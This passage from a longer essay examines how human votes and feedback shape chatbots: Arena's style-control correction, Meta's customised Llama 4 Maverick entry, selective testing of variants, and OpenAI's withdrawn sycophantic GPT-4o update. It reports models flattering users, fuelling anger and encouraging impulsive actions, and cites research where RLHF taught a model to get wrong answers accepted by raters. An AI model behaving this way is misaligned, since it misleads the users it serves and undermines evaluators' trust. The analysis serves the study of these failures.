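This standard can enter a reward model without anyone comparing texts. Later in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty and colleagues added 180 human-written paragraphs to the training data. They gave a score of 10 to every paragraph by an award-winning author and 7.5 to every paragraph that an MFA student had published in a prestigious literary magazine. After retraining, the model rated writing by award-winning authors well above writing by language models. That result partly reflects the assigned scores, which were based on the judgement of prize juries and magazine editors.

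The fine-tuning results weakly suggest that the two groups' preferences overlap. When the models improved by the trained readers' standard, general readers also liked their writing more, choosing it for quality 70% of the time instead of 57%. General readers may therefore respond to some of the same qualities without being able to pick them out reliably. The comparison is indirect because the prompted excerpts covered more authors and came from three different models.

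The distinction affects which data a developer should buy. If general readers overlook faults that would eventually annoy them, training on professional edits will serve them better than training on their own votes. If they just enjoy a more ornate and explicit style, training on those edits will remove something they like. An experimenter could test this by giving general readers 20 stories from the same model over several weeks and checking whether their preferences move towards the writers'. Romance editors, or critics trained outside the United States, could also mark the same paragraphs to show whether they object to the same phrases.

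## Chatbots that won votes: Llama 4 and GPT-4o in April 2025

In April 2025, Meta and OpenAI each had a new chatbot that ordinary users liked in tests. Meta's ranked second on Arena's leaderboard with long, emoji-filled answers, but Meta had not released that version. OpenAI's was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout because it flattered people. In both cases users judged the chatbots favourably themselves, so a reward model's mistakes can't explain those verdicts.

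### The version that Meta entered

Llama 4 Maverick is an open-weight language model. In an announcement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Meta claimed that an "experimental chat version" scored 1417 on Arena, then called LMArena. That score put it second, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Developers could download Maverick, but not this experimental version.

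After questions from users, Arena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, including the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder (2025) found that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. The newsletter thezvi quotes readers who were baffled by the votes. One called the winning answers "absurdly obnoxious and bad", and another joked that the way to win on the site was to start by praising the user. These readers had seen many of the answers together and knew which model wrote them, whereas voters see one anonymous pair at a time.

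In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model "to optimize for human preference". Arena also said it was updating its policies. Meta replied that it often tries different variants and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. But Meta had not explained that the score did not apply to the model people could download.

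Arena then tested the released model. AI News reports that it ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Tuning for conversation may explain much of the gap in ranking, although Meta did not publish exactly how the two versions differed.

### Taking length out of the score

Arena already had a way to estimate how much a model owed to its style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that started the site, describes the method, called style control. It adds the difference in style between two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

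P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B) + γz))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the two models' scores, z measures how much longer A's answer is, and γ is how much voters value length. The regression can estimate γ and all the models' scores together because the same model writes longer answers in some battles than in others. If models win more often when their answers are longer than the opponent's, γ is positive.

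To calculate z, LMSYS divides the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, then normalises the result across battles. Before normalisation, the result is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS treats headings, lists and bold type in the same way, each with its own γ.

Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. Between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer would win about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contained them.

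The correction can reverse the order of two models. Suppose an ornate model and a plain model have each played many battles against the same reference model, whose score is 0. The ornate model's answers are one unit longer than the reference model's, while the plain model's are the same length.

| | Wins against the reference model | Score from votes alone | Value of extra length | Score after style control |
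|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ornate model | 60% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Plain model | 57% | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |

On Arena's scale, the ornate model leads by about 21 points before the correction and trails by about 22 afterwards. Both figures come from the same votes, but the regression attributes some of the ornate model's wins to length.

When LMSYS first applied the correction to real votes in August 2024, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

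In April 2025, Arena tried adding emoji and tone, using a language model to classify each chatbot's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. With these additions, the experimental Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which had a more subdued style, rose.

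### What the correction can't separate

Style control can take away credit that a model deserves. LMSYS gives the example of worked reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Its analysis is observational, and a randomised trial that showed voters longer and shorter versions of the same content would better isolate the effect of length.

The correction can also miss undeserved credit, because it covers only the features that someone has thought to measure. Before April 2025, a model that opened with praise could keep any votes the praise won, except where it made the answer longer. The correction doesn't change the votes themselves, so a developer who trains on them without a similar adjustment will still teach a model to write long answers.

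In creative work, it is often unclear what should count as style. Headings are decoration in an answer about tax, but on a web page they are part of the design. If Arena corrected its image rankings for strong colour, it would penalise garish pictures as well as those where strong colour was the right choice.

Voters could also rate each quality separately. *Style Over Substance* (2025) proposes separate ratings because it found that people and judge models rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Separate ratings made judge models noticeably better at evaluating factual accuracy but did not significantly improve crowdsourced evaluations.

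### Picking the winner from 27 variants

A developer can also fit a chatbot to voters' taste by testing many versions and keeping the one voters like best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 models that Meta tested on Arena under anonymous names before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests this way can publish the best score and withhold the rest. The researchers acknowledge that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

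Some of the gain from choosing the highest score is luck. If a company entered 27 identical copies of a model, each with a margin of error of 20 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, so there was no evidence that the copies differed. For the same reason, picking the higher score would be misleading.

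The two sides disagree about the size of this effect. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says the gain fades as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the simulated gain depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed.

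If voters actually prefer some variants, the gain from selecting them will persist in new votes. Two versions of Aya Vision 32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks, scored 1059 and 1097. Arena considers this kind of selection useful because it helps developers find their best models, and argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model. But that assumes the models voters prefer are better. If one of 27 variants wins because it flatters people more, the company will choose it without having trained any model on votes, and it will still score higher in new votes.

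Arena also responded that it publishes scores only for models that the developer releases. This disappointed Willison, because a company could still test dozens of models and choose which to release after seeing their scores.

Private testing also gives developers more of the site's data, and Singh and colleagues tested how useful that data is by fine-tuning a model on different mixtures of examples. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, but helped little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a judge model instead of voters. The experiment therefore shows that developers can train for Arena-like prompts, but it doesn't show how many human votes they would win by doing so.

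### How Arena ranks models now

Arena later adopted several safeguards. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of a model first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version. That month, it also began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns, according to its changelog.

Style control now appears to be the default for ordinary chat. In August 2025, Arena switched its search leaderboard back to the plain Bradley–Terry formula because style affected votes on search answers differently. In May 2026, it added two more corrections like style control, for comparisons made mid-conversation. In these, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier answers. The second bias could be a taste for consistency, since a matching tone may make the new answer seem to fit better.

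In July 2026, Arena introduced rankings that also count factual accuracy, according to its *Product Changelog*. Accuracy has a weight of 25%. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that a higher weight could favour a short, entirely true answer over a much more helpful one that is 90% true. The new measure gave further evidence that votes and accuracy can diverge. Arena found that preference scores had risen over time for nearly all developers, while only OpenAI's flagship models had steadily become more accurate.

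### The update that users liked

OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but the user giving the rating may also be the person the answer praises.

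Suppose a user shows the chatbot a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.6 on the main reward and 0.2 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.7. If the thumbs-up score is added with a weight of 0.2, the candid answer totals 0.64 and the flattering one 0.54. With a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer comes out ahead, 0.75 to 0.70, even though it scores lower on the main reward.

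OpenAI believes something like this happened. Its early assessment is that the update combined several changes that had each seemed beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. The company has not published a comparison with a version of the update that lacked the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

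Besides praising people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests specifically measured flattery, although the company's published guidelines discouraged it. Experienced staff had also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem. These impressions were the only grounds for holding back the update. OpenAI made what it later called "the wrong call" and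 launched the update because the users had responded well.

### When people notice a problem before they can name it

The testers' warning was easy to dismiss because it was vague. OpenAI could count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and compare benchmark scores, but it could not check a feeling that the model was slightly off. A developer can write a test for flattery only after someone has recognised flattery as the problem, and until then the only evidence may be the unease of experienced people.

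In design and writing, it is normal to notice a fault before being able to explain it. An art director may know a poster is wrong before she can explain that the photograph and the lettering belong to different decades. If her employer accepts only objections backed by a measurement, it will print the poster anyway.

But hunches can be wrong. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI training, describes how hard it is to tell what is off about a model, and how testers can convince themselves that it is good or bad. A new style can also feel wrong just because it is new. OpenAI's account describes one case in which the testers were right, but not how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so nobody outside the company can tell how reliable their hunches are.

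OpenAI could find out by having testers record their doubts before they see any user data, and later checking which updates it had to change or withdraw. In the meantime, a hunch could be a reason to investigate further without giving any one tester a veto. For example, the company could extend the trial by two weeks and ask the uneasy testers to collect the answers that bothered them. Comparing 50 such answers may reveal a pattern that is hard to describe from a single one.

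OpenAI has promised to give such impressions more weight, and to block a launch because of them even when users' ratings look good. It also plans to let users choose between personalities, because no single default can suit 500 million people a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. More choice would help people who want a terse or warm chatbot, but it would not protect those who choose a flattering one.

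### Testing without a right answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) had already measured how human feedback can teach a model to mislead its raters. Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. The researchers knew which answers were wrong, so they could count how often people accepted them. After training on human feedback, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted more of its wrong answers.

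Some of Arena's votes can be checked in the same way. Surge AI, which sells expert judgement and so has an interest in criticising amateur votes, describes an Arena voter who preferred an answer that wrongly claimed a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

No such calculation can show that a voter chose the wrong poster, because counting wrong choices requires first deciding which posters are bad, and that is the judgement in question. Developers have to use less direct evidence.

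The easiest check is to have the same voters compare the same two answers a day later, still without knowing which model wrote them. If the answer with more emoji loses much of its lead, the first votes probably reflected haste. If it keeps its lead, the voters may really prefer it, or the same features may have misled them twice. Asking voters for reasons can distort the result, since people may choose whichever answer is easier to defend.

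A panel of experts may notice faults that voters miss, as OpenAI's testers did. But experts often disagree with one another, and trained readers' objections to a story may partly reflect the taste of their profession. Researchers could test this by showing ordinary users 20 answers from the same model and pointing out the feature that the experts object to. If most users begin to mind it too, the experts probably noticed something that a single comparison hides. If users still like it, the two groups may want different things. Pointing out the feature could also influence users, so some of them should see the same 20 answers without comment.

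OpenAI said in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer trial would test for that mistake more directly, since users may like praise in one answer but find it irritating after a hundred. The company could give randomly chosen users the old or the new version for a month, then let them try the other and choose which to keep. It would also have to count the people who stopped using the chatbot, because a survey of those who stayed would leave out many who disliked it. People can grow fond of whatever they are used to, so a preference for the familiar version would be weak evidence that it was better.

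Developers can also look at what people do with the results. In June 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard for agents that uses signals such as whether users download a file or have to ask again. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking based on comparisons users make during ordinary chats, after which the system suggests switching to the winning model. Someone trying to finish a task has more reason to notice a useless answer than a visitor who came to vote.

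Frequent use is not enough evidence, though, because a flattered user may come back more often. OpenAI had already looked at usage patterns in its trial and still launched the model. Better evidence would come from people who don't talk to the chatbot themselves, such as customers who have to use a website it designed or an editor who receives a story it helped to write. Even these results depend on other things, since a concert may sell out because people love the band, whatever they think of the poster the chatbot designed.
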